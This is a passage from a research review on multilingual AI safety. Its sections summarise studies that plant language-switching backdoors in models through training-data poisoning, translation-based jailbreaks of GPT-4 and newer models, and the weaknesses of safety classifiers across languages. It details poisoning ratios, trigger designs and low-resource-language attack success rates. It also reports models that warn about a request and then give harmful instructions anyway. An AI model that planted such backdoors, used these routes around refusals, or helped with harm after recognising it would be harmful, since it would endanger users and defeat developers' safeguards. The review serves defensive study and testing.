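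Near-trigger accuracy, by contrast, recovered quickly during clean training. Poisoning had lowered it somewhat, so the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Because this accuracy recovered while the response to the real trigger was still fairly strong, clean training makes the backdoor harder to trigger by accident for a while. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the poisoned model's scores on seven of them were all within about one percentage point of the original's.

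### French and German triggers in Gaperon

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted backdoors throughout the pretraining of a family of French-English models, whereas Pythia's poisoned training was a short stretch added to an existing run. Each Gaperon model was trained on between 2 and 4 trillion tokens. One trigger switches English text to French and another switches it to German. The training data included 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, each used once. The triggers themselves made up less than 0.0001% of all tokens.

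| Model | French trigger works | German trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These rates come from 1,000 web documents newer than the training data. They show that a backdoor can take hold in a realistic amount of pretraining data without any repetition. The 25,600 samples were about a hundred times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, so this result doesn't establish how few would have been enough.

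A trigger may need a minimum number of training examples to work. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, included 50 conversations with a German-reply trigger, each repeated twice. In early tests described in *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) could not get the released models to respond to the trigger reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples.

Godey and colleagues released the Gaperon models so that others could study backdoors whose triggers are known. The models would be a good test for an ARCA-style search, because the auditor could check whether the search finds the trigger or just another string that produces French.

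### How a trigger changes the language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Gaperon triggers use the same parts of the model as ordinary French and German text. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. To find the heads that matter for a trigger, they ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They found the heads for ordinary language similarly, by comparing English contexts with contexts in other languages.

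They then compared the top ten heads from each search, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so between three and six of the ten heads were the same. Two random choices of ten heads would give an index below 0.01. The trigger therefore works partly through components the model already uses to decide which language to write in.

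Switching off the shared heads gave less consistent results. It clearly disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on so much French that it is a kind of default for them.

Finding a trigger's traces inside a model is also easier than removing its effect. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 1.5B and 8B models and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off often did nothing. The features that did affect the output were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In one set-up with the 8B model, switching off such features cut the rate of French replies to triggered prompts by 79 percentage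 points. In another, artificially activating one led to French continuations for 95% of ordinary English prompts.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of the French trigger, found that the signal crosses the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, according to Antoun and colleagues. (A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, here the language, from the hidden state.) In the Opus 4.6 transcripts, by contrast, the language of the reply was readable long before the reply. The comparison is loose because the models and tools differ, but it suggests that a check for unexpected languages inside a model could catch an accident like Anthropic's and still miss a planted trigger.

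### Number lists that teach German

In all the cases so far, someone reading the training data could have seen the foreign text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in German using examples that contained no German.

Clarke and colleagues' experiment builds on "subliminal learning", an earlier finding that one model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that were lists of whole numbers and used these as the poisoned examples. The clean examples were number lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

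They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them everyday questions in English, such as a request for a short story:

| Training data | German replies when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72.0% |

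The model in the last row never replied in German to prompts with other names or no name. Adding clean data also lengthens training and enlarges the dataset, but the middle two rows show that neither change has much effect on its own, so the clean lists themselves must be contributing something.

The clean lists provide a contrast with the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the rate of German replies was 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90% with the names. The rate was also 0% when they replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and fell back to 0% when every example was poisoned.

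The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern, because each run was tested on only 50 prompts that mentioned Michael, and a second set of runs gave 36.7% instead of 58.7% for the same mixture. This attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, the model learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400.

Teachers that answered in Spanish or French also produced a backdoor, though a weaker one than with German. A single model could learn five triggers at once when each name suited its language, such as Pierre for French and Dmitri for Russian (for Swahili, it produced only repetitive text). With common American names, it learned only German and French, so the model probably relied partly on associations it already had between names and languages.

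### Why clean data can strengthen the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a small regression model. In every poisoned example, two things occur together: the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). German could belong to either. Let $u$ be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task, and $v$ the part it attributes to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the regression amounts to choosing $u$ and $v$ to minimise

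$$n_p (1 - u - v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

The first term is small when the task and trigger together account for the German in the poisoned examples. The other two terms are penalties. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the student's tendency to stay close to the original model, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task takes up most of the prompt and the whole reply, while the trigger is a single name, so a small adjustment tied to the task can have the same effect as a large one tied to the name. With only poisoned data, the student therefore learns to link the change in language almost entirely to the task. An everyday question about Michael contains the name but no number list, so the reply stays in English.

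Clean lists make that attribution expensive, because they contain the task without the trait. Each one adds to the penalty on $u$ and pushes the credit towards the name. Solving for $v$ gives the share of the trait that appears when the prompt contains only the trigger:

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a$ to 50 and $c$ to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, $v$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists with $q = 1$ raises $v$ to 0.76. Adding any amount of unrelated data, for which $q = 0$, leaves $v$ at about 0.03.

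The formula matches the shape of the results, but it was written to explain them, and its constants weren't measured. It also fails when there is no clean data. In that case, $v$ can never exceed $a/(a+c)$, or about 0.03, however many poisoned examples there are. But Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, started answering Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it did so every time. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

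This result may be compatible with the finding that clean data hardly matters for the Pythia backdoor. Each poisoned sample in that experiment contains its own contrast, with English before the trigger and German after it, and the mixture always included plenty of other English text. The Pythia runs may already have had far more clean data than was useful.

The same reasoning might apply to Opus 4.6. Its faulty pairs were presumably mixed with far more English prompts that had English replies. If so, the model could not have learned to answer English prompts in general with Russian, and must have learned to link Russian to whatever distinguished the translated prompts from the rest. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why the model responded so strongly to faint hints about the writer's native language.

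The number lists are much harder to catch when checking training data than the mismatched pairs, because a language identification model can't detect a language in a list of digits. Training a test model on the suspicious examples alone would also be misleading, because the model would still answer in English.

### A stand-in for worse behaviour

These researchers use unexpected German because it is harmless and easy to measure, not because it is their main worry. They can release a model with a language backdoor for others to study, and a program can score thousands of completions without a human or another language model judging how bad each one is. Whole paragraphs of German are also much easier for a language identification model to classify than the three-token fragments ARCA relied on.

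A backdoor that makes a model switch languages is also useful in pretraining because researchers can test it before safety training. A model without safety training will continue a harmful text in a harmful way with or without a trigger, so researchers can't tell whether a backdoor for harmful answers has worked until safety training is finished. Suddenly changing to German is abnormal at every stage, so Souly and colleagues could follow the backdoor as the model learned it. They also argue that the measurement is largely independent of how capable the model is, but this is true only if the model can already write the target language.

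The case for extending findings about language switching to harmful behaviour is strongest for how models learn a backdoor, because the two have been compared directly. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data increased a hundredfold.

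Clarke and colleagues also ran a harmful version of the experiment. Their poisoned examples were replies that cheat on a simple task, each paired with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked it only to pass the grading. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model before this training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it stayed near 4.5% under an ordinary system prompt. The effect is in the same direction as with German but much smaller, and the figures depend on a language model's judgement and on each run's highest rate.

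Harmful backdoors may not work the same way inside a model. Gaperon already writes French in normal use, so a trigger only has to activate that ability, whereas a harmful answer may depend on abilities that safety training has suppressed. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors also take over existing components. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* warns against assuming that its findings apply to triggers for harmful text.

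The evidence on removing the planted behaviour applies least to real attacks. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by teaching their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they knew that the planted behaviour involved German and trained directly against it, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor can't do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a harmful behaviour planted during pretraining survived ordinary post-training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

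## Harmful requests translated into other languages

An attacker needs only a public translation service to translate a harmful request, not the access to a model's training data that planting a backdoor requires. In 2023, two research groups tested whether translation could work as a jailbreak (a way around a model's safety training) and get harmful answers from OpenAI's models.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

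In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, into 12 languages. They gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using greedy decoding, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators then labelled each reply as harmful if it engaged with the request, a refusal if it recognised the harm and declined, or unclear if it was nonsense or did neither.

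| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful, leaving out unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Mandarin | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 3% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

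Yong and colleagues class the first four languages as low-resource. For 79% of the instructions, a translation into at least one of the four produced a harmful reply. A popular English jailbreak based on role-play succeeded 56% of the time on the same model, though it produced more detailed answers than the translations did.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* compares the 79% with a rate of under 15% for high-resource languages, but the two figures are calculated differently. The 79% is the share of instructions that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages, while 15% is the upper limit for each high- or mid-resource language alone. Counted the same way as the 79%, the combined rate was 11% for the four high-resource languages and 22% for the four mid-resource ones.

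Counting a success in any language always gives a figure at least as high as the best single language. If $p_\ell$ is the success rate in language $\ell$, and success in one language is independent of success in the others, the combined rate is

$$1 - \prod_{\ell} (1 - p_\ell)$$

If success in each language were independent, the combined success rate for the four low-resource languages would be 84%. The measured rate is slightly lower because some instructions worked in several languages and others in none. The combined rate reasonably measures what a persistent attacker can achieve, but a person who tried only Zulu would have succeeded 53% of the time. The extra attempts don't explain the gap with English, because four attempts that each succeed 1% of the time can succeed on at most 4% of the instructions.

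### MultiJail and accidental jailbreaks

People might also get harmful answers just by writing in their own language. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this alongside deliberate attacks in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, MultiJail, has 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. In the "unintentional" scenario, the model receives only the translated prompt. In the "intentional" scenario, it also receives an English jailbreak, the same role-play prompt that Yong and colleagues used for comparison.

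| Input | ChatGPT, unsafe replies | GPT-4, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| English request | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Translated request (average of nine languages) | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| English jailbreak and English request | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| English jailbreak and translated request | 80.9% | 40.7% |

Without the jailbreak, requests in low-resource languages drew roughly three times as many unsafe replies as requests in high-resource ones. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 3.6% for high-resource languages and 10.2% for low-resource ones. With the jailbreak, the language's resource level mattered much less. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instructions largely determine the model's response. The table supports this, because adding the jailbreak raised the unsafe rate far more than translating the request did.

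GPT-4's 10.2% for low-resource languages is far below the 53% that Yong and colleagues measured in Zulu, although both groups used the same version of the model. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. Both studies included Bengali and got similar results for it, 12.7% on MultiJail and 13.3% on AdvBench. But Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource. Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which MultiJail doesn't cover, have far less text online than Bengali. The prompts also differ, so the agreement on Bengali could be partly luck.

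Deng and colleagues also counted a prompt as successful if it worked in at least one of the nine languages. For GPT-4 without the jailbreak, this rate was 27.3%. If successes had been independent across languages, with an average rate of 6%, it would have been at least 42%, so the same prompts must often have worked in several languages. Some of the weakness therefore seems to lie in particular requests, whatever the language. With the jailbreak added, the rate rose to 79.05%. The similarity to Yong and colleagues' 79.04% is a coincidence, since only the Deng figure includes an English jailbreak.

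### Does the model understand the request?

Yong and colleagues explain their results as mismatched generalisation, a term they take from earlier work on jailbreaks. A model learns many languages in pretraining, but its safety training doesn't carry over to all of them. It can therefore understand and answer a harmful request in Zulu without having learned to refuse it in that language. Training data still normally covers many languages. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* describes a multilingual collection with strong coverage of English.

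A less worrying explanation is that the model misunderstands the request, so it doesn't refuse but gives a useless answer. A lenient grader might still count that answer as harmful because it is roughly on topic.

The two explanations can both be partly true. Let $u$ be the share of requests that the model understands well enough to give a clear reply, and $r$ the share of those that it refuses. The attack success rate is then

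$$a = u\,(1 - r)$$

Moving to a rarer language can help the attacker by lowering $r$, but it can also hinder the attack by lowering $u$. An attack should therefore work best in a language that the model knows fairly well but in which it has learned little about refusing.

The GPT-4 results fit this pattern. If unclear replies count as misunderstandings, GPT-4 understood 70% of the Zulu requests ($u = 0.70$) but only 33% of the Hmong ones ($u = 0.33$). Among requests that got a clear reply, GPT-4 refused a smaller share in Hmong than in Zulu, but Zulu was still the better attack because GPT-4 understood it more often. Misunderstanding accounts for many of the failed attacks in Hmong and Guarani, but it can't easily explain why refusals were so rare among the clear replies.

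In the unclear replies, GPT-4 misunderstood the prompt. When asked for a "script" that would break into a computer, it sometimes interpreted the word as a script for a play. In other replies, it repeated phrases, explained what a virus is instead of how to make one, or named the prompt's language and translated the prompt into English.

Treating every unclear reply as a misunderstanding is crude, since a model that can translate a request into English has understood at least part of it. The harmful category is also broad, because a reply only has to engage with the request to count. Yong and colleagues report that many of the harmful replies were coherent and on topic after translation, but they didn't measure how useful the replies would be.

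More recent work on Indian languages gives a clearer test. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated 280 harmful prompts into five languages and had bilingual reviewers correct the translations. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, and used a larger Llama model to judge whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
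|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Between English and Gujarati, refusals fell by 17.3 percentage points and harmful replies rose by 17.3 points, so the "neither" column did not change. Kannada is similar. If misunderstanding were the main problem, that column should grow as refusals fall, so these results favour mismatched generalisation. However, the "neither" column is only what remains after subtracting the other two, and would be slightly too low if the judge labelled some replies as both refusals and harmful.

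In Shukla and colleagues' table, 56% of English replies also fall into neither category, so the table doesn't support their claim that, as a general pattern, evasive and off-topic replies are much more common in the Indian languages than in English. Their example is a Kannada question about phishing that a model answered with facts about the Kannada language and the silk of Karnataka. Half of the prompts came from a set that mostly produced hallucinated or off-topic replies, which may explain why the "neither" column is close to half in every language.

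Attack success rates also varied widely between the models behind these averages. Llama-3-8B's rate exceeded 45% in both Gujarati and Kannada, so the other two models can't have averaged more than about 10%. Mismatched generalisation may be severe in one model and mild in another from the same period.

Bad translation can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, checked the 19 harmful prompts in Latvian that models had agreed to answer and found that two had become harmless in translation. At that rate, about a tenth of the apparent successes would be false.

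### From 2024 to the present

By 2024, the pattern from GPT-4 no longer held for every leading model. Kanepajs and colleagues gave five models 100 harmful prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, and fitted the probability of a harmful prompt being accepted with

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 X)}}$$

where $X$ is the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. A negative $\beta_1$ means that models comply more often in languages with less text. It was clearly negative for GPT-4o (−0.15) and Mistral Large 2 (−0.19), but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B. If the logarithm is natural, a language with a tenth as much text has odds of compliance about 1.4 times as high in GPT-4o and 1.5 times as high in Mistral Large 2. These are modest effects next to the gap between English and Zulu in 2023, but few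 EU languages are as scarce online as Zulu.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026), Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans. With 47 MultiJail prompts that had translated well, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They conclude that simply translating a request no longer works well.

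That is a fair description of these models, but the improvement since 2023 is smaller than they suggest. They compare their Swahili result with a rate of 83.49%, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, but this can't be the rate for plain translation. With translation alone, ChatGPT's rate averaged 14.9% over three low-resource languages and was 28.3% for Bengali, which leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. The 83.49% probably comes from the scenario that added an English jailbreak. Without the jailbreak, Swahili and Javanese together averaged about 9% on GPT-4, so the newer results for Swahili are hardly an improvement.

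The Zulu results are better evidence of progress, since the rate was 53% for GPT-4 in 2023 and no more than 17.4% for any of the seven newer models. But the 2023 figure comes from AdvBench and the newer ones from MultiJail, so some of the drop may be due to the different prompts.

Spreading a harmful request over several messages worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations that had jailbroken models in English, translated them automatically, and sent them message by message. They then had native speakers improve the translated opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

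| Language | Harmful, automatic translation | Harmful, human testers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

In the automatic test, attacks succeeded most often in English, partly because the test used conversations chosen for having worked in English. Zulu and Xhosa also produced more irrelevant and garbled replies, and Marx and Dunaiski attributed the lower success rates in these languages to poor translation rather than better safeguards. They found correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and attack success. Correlations this high probably compare averages for the four languages, and four data points are too few to establish much.

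The human tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. Success rose by about 12 percentage points in both Zulu and Xhosa, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translation. But it rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The human testers could adapt to each reply, and this alone might explain the gains. Better translation should help an attacker if misunderstanding limits attacks in Zulu, but a proper test would change only the translation.

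### The joint testing exercise

Government institutes have begun testing this too. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Native speakers wrote or checked the translations, and human judgements overrode an automatic judge's.

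On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but the report doesn't specify which model had which score. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

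English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14% lower. When annotators compared Cantonese and English replies, cases where only the Cantonese reply was acceptable were as common as cases where only the English one was. Japanese and Korean are also not low-resource languages, so the amount of text available in a language only partly predicts where safeguards fail.

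Neither mismatched generalisation nor misunderstanding seems to explain all the replies on its own. Nonsense was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, as the misunderstanding explanation predicts. But in Telugu, Swahili, Cantonese, Malay and Mandarin, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. When the warning fits the request, the model has evidently understood it and some safety training has reached the language, but recognising the harm doesn't lead the model to withhold help. This also happened in English, particularly on privacy, so it isn't purely a language problem.

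The rates are approximate because the main results come from one run per language and most languages had few annotators. A reply also had to be both relevant and safe to count as acceptable, so a lower score can include irrelevant but harmless replies. Automatic judging would have made the rates less reliable, since the judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, often because it accepted replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful details.

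### What developers and outside testers report

Many evaluations of newer models don't measure whether a model complies with harmful requests in low-resource languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven frontier models in January 2026. Its multilingual tests used five of them as safety judges, which had to tell harmful text from harmless text in 18 languages. On one public dataset of prompts, all five had an average F1 between 0.81 and 0.85. On a harder dataset based on national AI rules, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 and Doubao 1.8 scored 0.33.

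A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it, as the warnings followed by instructions show. A separate part of the same evaluation tested refusals under 30 kinds of jailbreak. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast stayed safe 97% of the time in English but only 3% in Chinese, even though Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages in the world. Ma and colleagues present this as an extreme case, so it gives little indication of how often safeguards fail to carry over to another language.

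Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of replies were harmless. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 99.53% were. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and some of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

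These figures pool all seven languages, so they could hide a high failure rate in one of them. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, the model could have scored 94.67% while failing on 37% of the requests in one language and none in the others. On claude.ai, the same calculation gives a failure rate of at most 3.3% in any one language. None of the seven is a low-resource language, so the results don't show how the model handles languages such as Zulu.

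OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, tests multilingual performance with knowledge questions in 14 languages, which measures ability rather than refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a more recent model, reports that it responds more safely to difficult requests than its predecessor, but a general improvement doesn't establish that safety improved as much in rare languages.

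Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports automated safety test results as changes in performance instead of absolute rates, so a small change could mean that safeguards were already strong or that they remained weak. Google has since released newer models, and its *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated in October 2026.

### The language of the request and the language of the reply

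Translating a request usually changes the language of the reply as well as that of the prompt. Anthropic notes that Claude typically responds in the language of the user's input, so a Zulu request normally gets a Zulu reply. If that reply is harmful, the model might have failed to detect the harm in the Zulu request, or it might be less likely to refuse when writing in Zulu.

None of the translation studies above varies the two languages independently, so they can't show which matters more. Yong et al. and Deng et al. translated the replies into English before judging them, and scored harm regardless of the reply's original language.

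In the joint exercise, models mixed languages in some replies in every language except English and French, and in Malay and Cantonese they mixed in similar languages. One question, written entirely in Telugu, asked whether a certain man was someone's parent. The reply switched between Telugu and English and ended with a repeated paragraph about the actress Reese Witherspoon. That is mainly a failure of quality. But Vij and colleagues didn't control the language of the replies, so their results can't establish whether mixing languages makes a harmful answer more likely. They suggest that future tests could instruct the model to stay in the intended language.

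Several studies mix languages within a prompt. In MultiJail's intentional scenario, the jailbreak was always in English, and translating only the request raised GPT-4's unsafe rate from 28.3% to 40.7%. This suggests the language of the request matters even when much of the prompt is in English. But the English part could also have affected which language the model replied in, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the request's language.

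Marx and Dunaiski describe two other attacks of this kind. In one, Upadhayay and Behzadan placed a harmful question in a low-resource language among harmless questions in other languages, and succeeded about 50% of the time. In the other, Song and colleagues translated individual tokens of a harmful request into different languages, and got harmful replies from GPT-4 40% of the time. Both attacks also disguise the request, the first by surrounding it with other questions and the second by breaking up its wording, so their success rates can't be attributed to the mixture of languages alone.

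A direct test would need four conditions, with requests in English or Zulu and an instruction to reply in English or Zulu. Let $h_{EZ}$ be the harmful reply rate for English requests with Zulu replies, and so on. The average effects of the request language and the reply language are

$$\Delta_{\text{request}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{ZE} - h_{EE}) + (h_{ZZ} - h_{EZ})\big]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reply}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{EZ} - h_{EE}) + (h_{ZZ} - h_{ZE})\big]$$

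The two add up to $h_{ZZ} - h_{EE}$, which an ordinary translation study measures if the model always replies in the language of the request. A gap of 50 percentage points between Zulu and English could therefore come from the language of the request alone, the language of the reply alone, or both.

The instruction about the reply language should appear in all four conditions, in the same language as the request, so that it doesn't create a mixed prompt. Models will sometimes reply in the wrong language anyway, as even GPT-4o did in the Language Confusion Benchmark. Dropping those replies could bias the result, because a model might be more likely to change language when it refuses. It would be safer to compare replies by the language the model was told to use, and report the actual language separately.

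GPT-4's unclear replies hint at a link between switching languages and less harmful output. When GPT-4 responded to a Hmong or Guarani request by translating it into English, it neither refused nor helped, which was less harmful than a fluent answer in the user's language would have been. The switch to English probably didn't cause this outcome, since GPT-4 was treating the request as a translation exercise.

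## Why a reply in the wrong language matters for safety

When GPT-4 answered Hmong requests by translating them into English, the replies were useless but not dangerous. Replies in the wrong language may still be a safety problem. They can do harm directly, because the user may be unable to read them and because safety classifiers and human reviewers may be worse at spotting a bad reply in the new language. They can also reveal a gap in safety training. If every safety example pairs a prompt with a reply in the same language, the training never covered replies that switch languages.

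Jones and colleagues make neither argument. They called the English completions unhelpful, not dangerous, so the case for danger needs other evidence.

### Replies the user can't read

A reply in the wrong language is most clearly harmful when it contains something the user urgently needs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English speaker in distress. Even perfect advice would have been useless to someone who couldn't read it, and a safety classifier would not have flagged the text.

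Some models often reply in the wrong language when prompted in a language they don't officially support. In the joint exercise by government institutes, one of the two models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other answered 3% in English, 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. One model answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time.

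Safety scores can hide this problem because a refusal counts as safe even if the user can't read it. Of the three open models that Deng and colleagues tested, Llama2-chat had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, but it gave many more invalid ones and tended to answer in English, which made it less usable for people who don't speak English.

A reply in the wrong language harms ordinary users who can't read it, which is a good reason to reduce language confusion. Unreadable replies don't make ARCA's prompts more dangerous, though, because an attacker who searches for a French prompt with a toxic English completion can presumably read English.

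### Safety classifiers in 17 languages

PolyGuardPrompts is a public test set of 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) collected scores on it for many open classifiers and added their own. The F1 scores below are averages over the 17 languages, first for spotting harmful prompts and then for spotting harmful replies.

| Classifier | F1, prompts | F1, replies |
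|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, 0.8B | – | 83.1 |

Both Shieldstral scores, both GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores and Qwen3Guard's prompt score come from a slightly different version of the test, so small differences between these and the other scores mean little. HaloGuard's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because its developers generated part of its training data from its failures on this same benchmark. Before that step, it scored 64.9.

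All four classifiers that have scores for both prompts and replies do worse on replies. This matters for cross-lingual prompt attacks, where the prompt may be harmless and only the reply harmful.

Averages over 17 languages also conceal large differences, as HaloGuard's results on replies show:

| Language | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% |
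| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% |

The test includes Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but no language as scarce online as Zulu or Hausa, where classifiers may well do worse. Qwen3Guard's developers say it covers 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind such classifiers is largely machine-translated from English safety data.

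*SingGuard* (2026) reports that several classifiers flag too few unsafe prompts in languages other than English, so their precision and accuracy stay high while their recall drops sharply. Only 16.6% of the replies in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 83.4% accurate.

Classifiers can also flag harmless text as unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses training data designed to keep its classifier from treating text as unsafe just because it is in a non-Latin script. A classifier with this flaw might block a harmless reply in Russian, much as LaMDA's classifier wrongly rated some German replies as unsafe.

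### Conversations in two languages

None of these scores measures how well a classifier handles a French prompt with an English reply. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that each record in HaloGuard's training data is in only one language, so it covers mixed text only partly.

Tests on mixed prompts suggest that the script can matter more than the mixing. *BanglaShield* (2026) compares harmful and harmless prompts in Bangla script, in a mixture of Bangla and other languages, and in Latin letters (romanised). On average, the F1 of six general-purpose language models fell by 2.4 points on mixed text and by 7.8 on romanised text, and dedicated safety classifiers did not close the gap. A classifier trained only on mixed prompts scored 85.9 on those but 42.9 on romanised prompts. These tests cover only prompts, and replies may be harder to classify.

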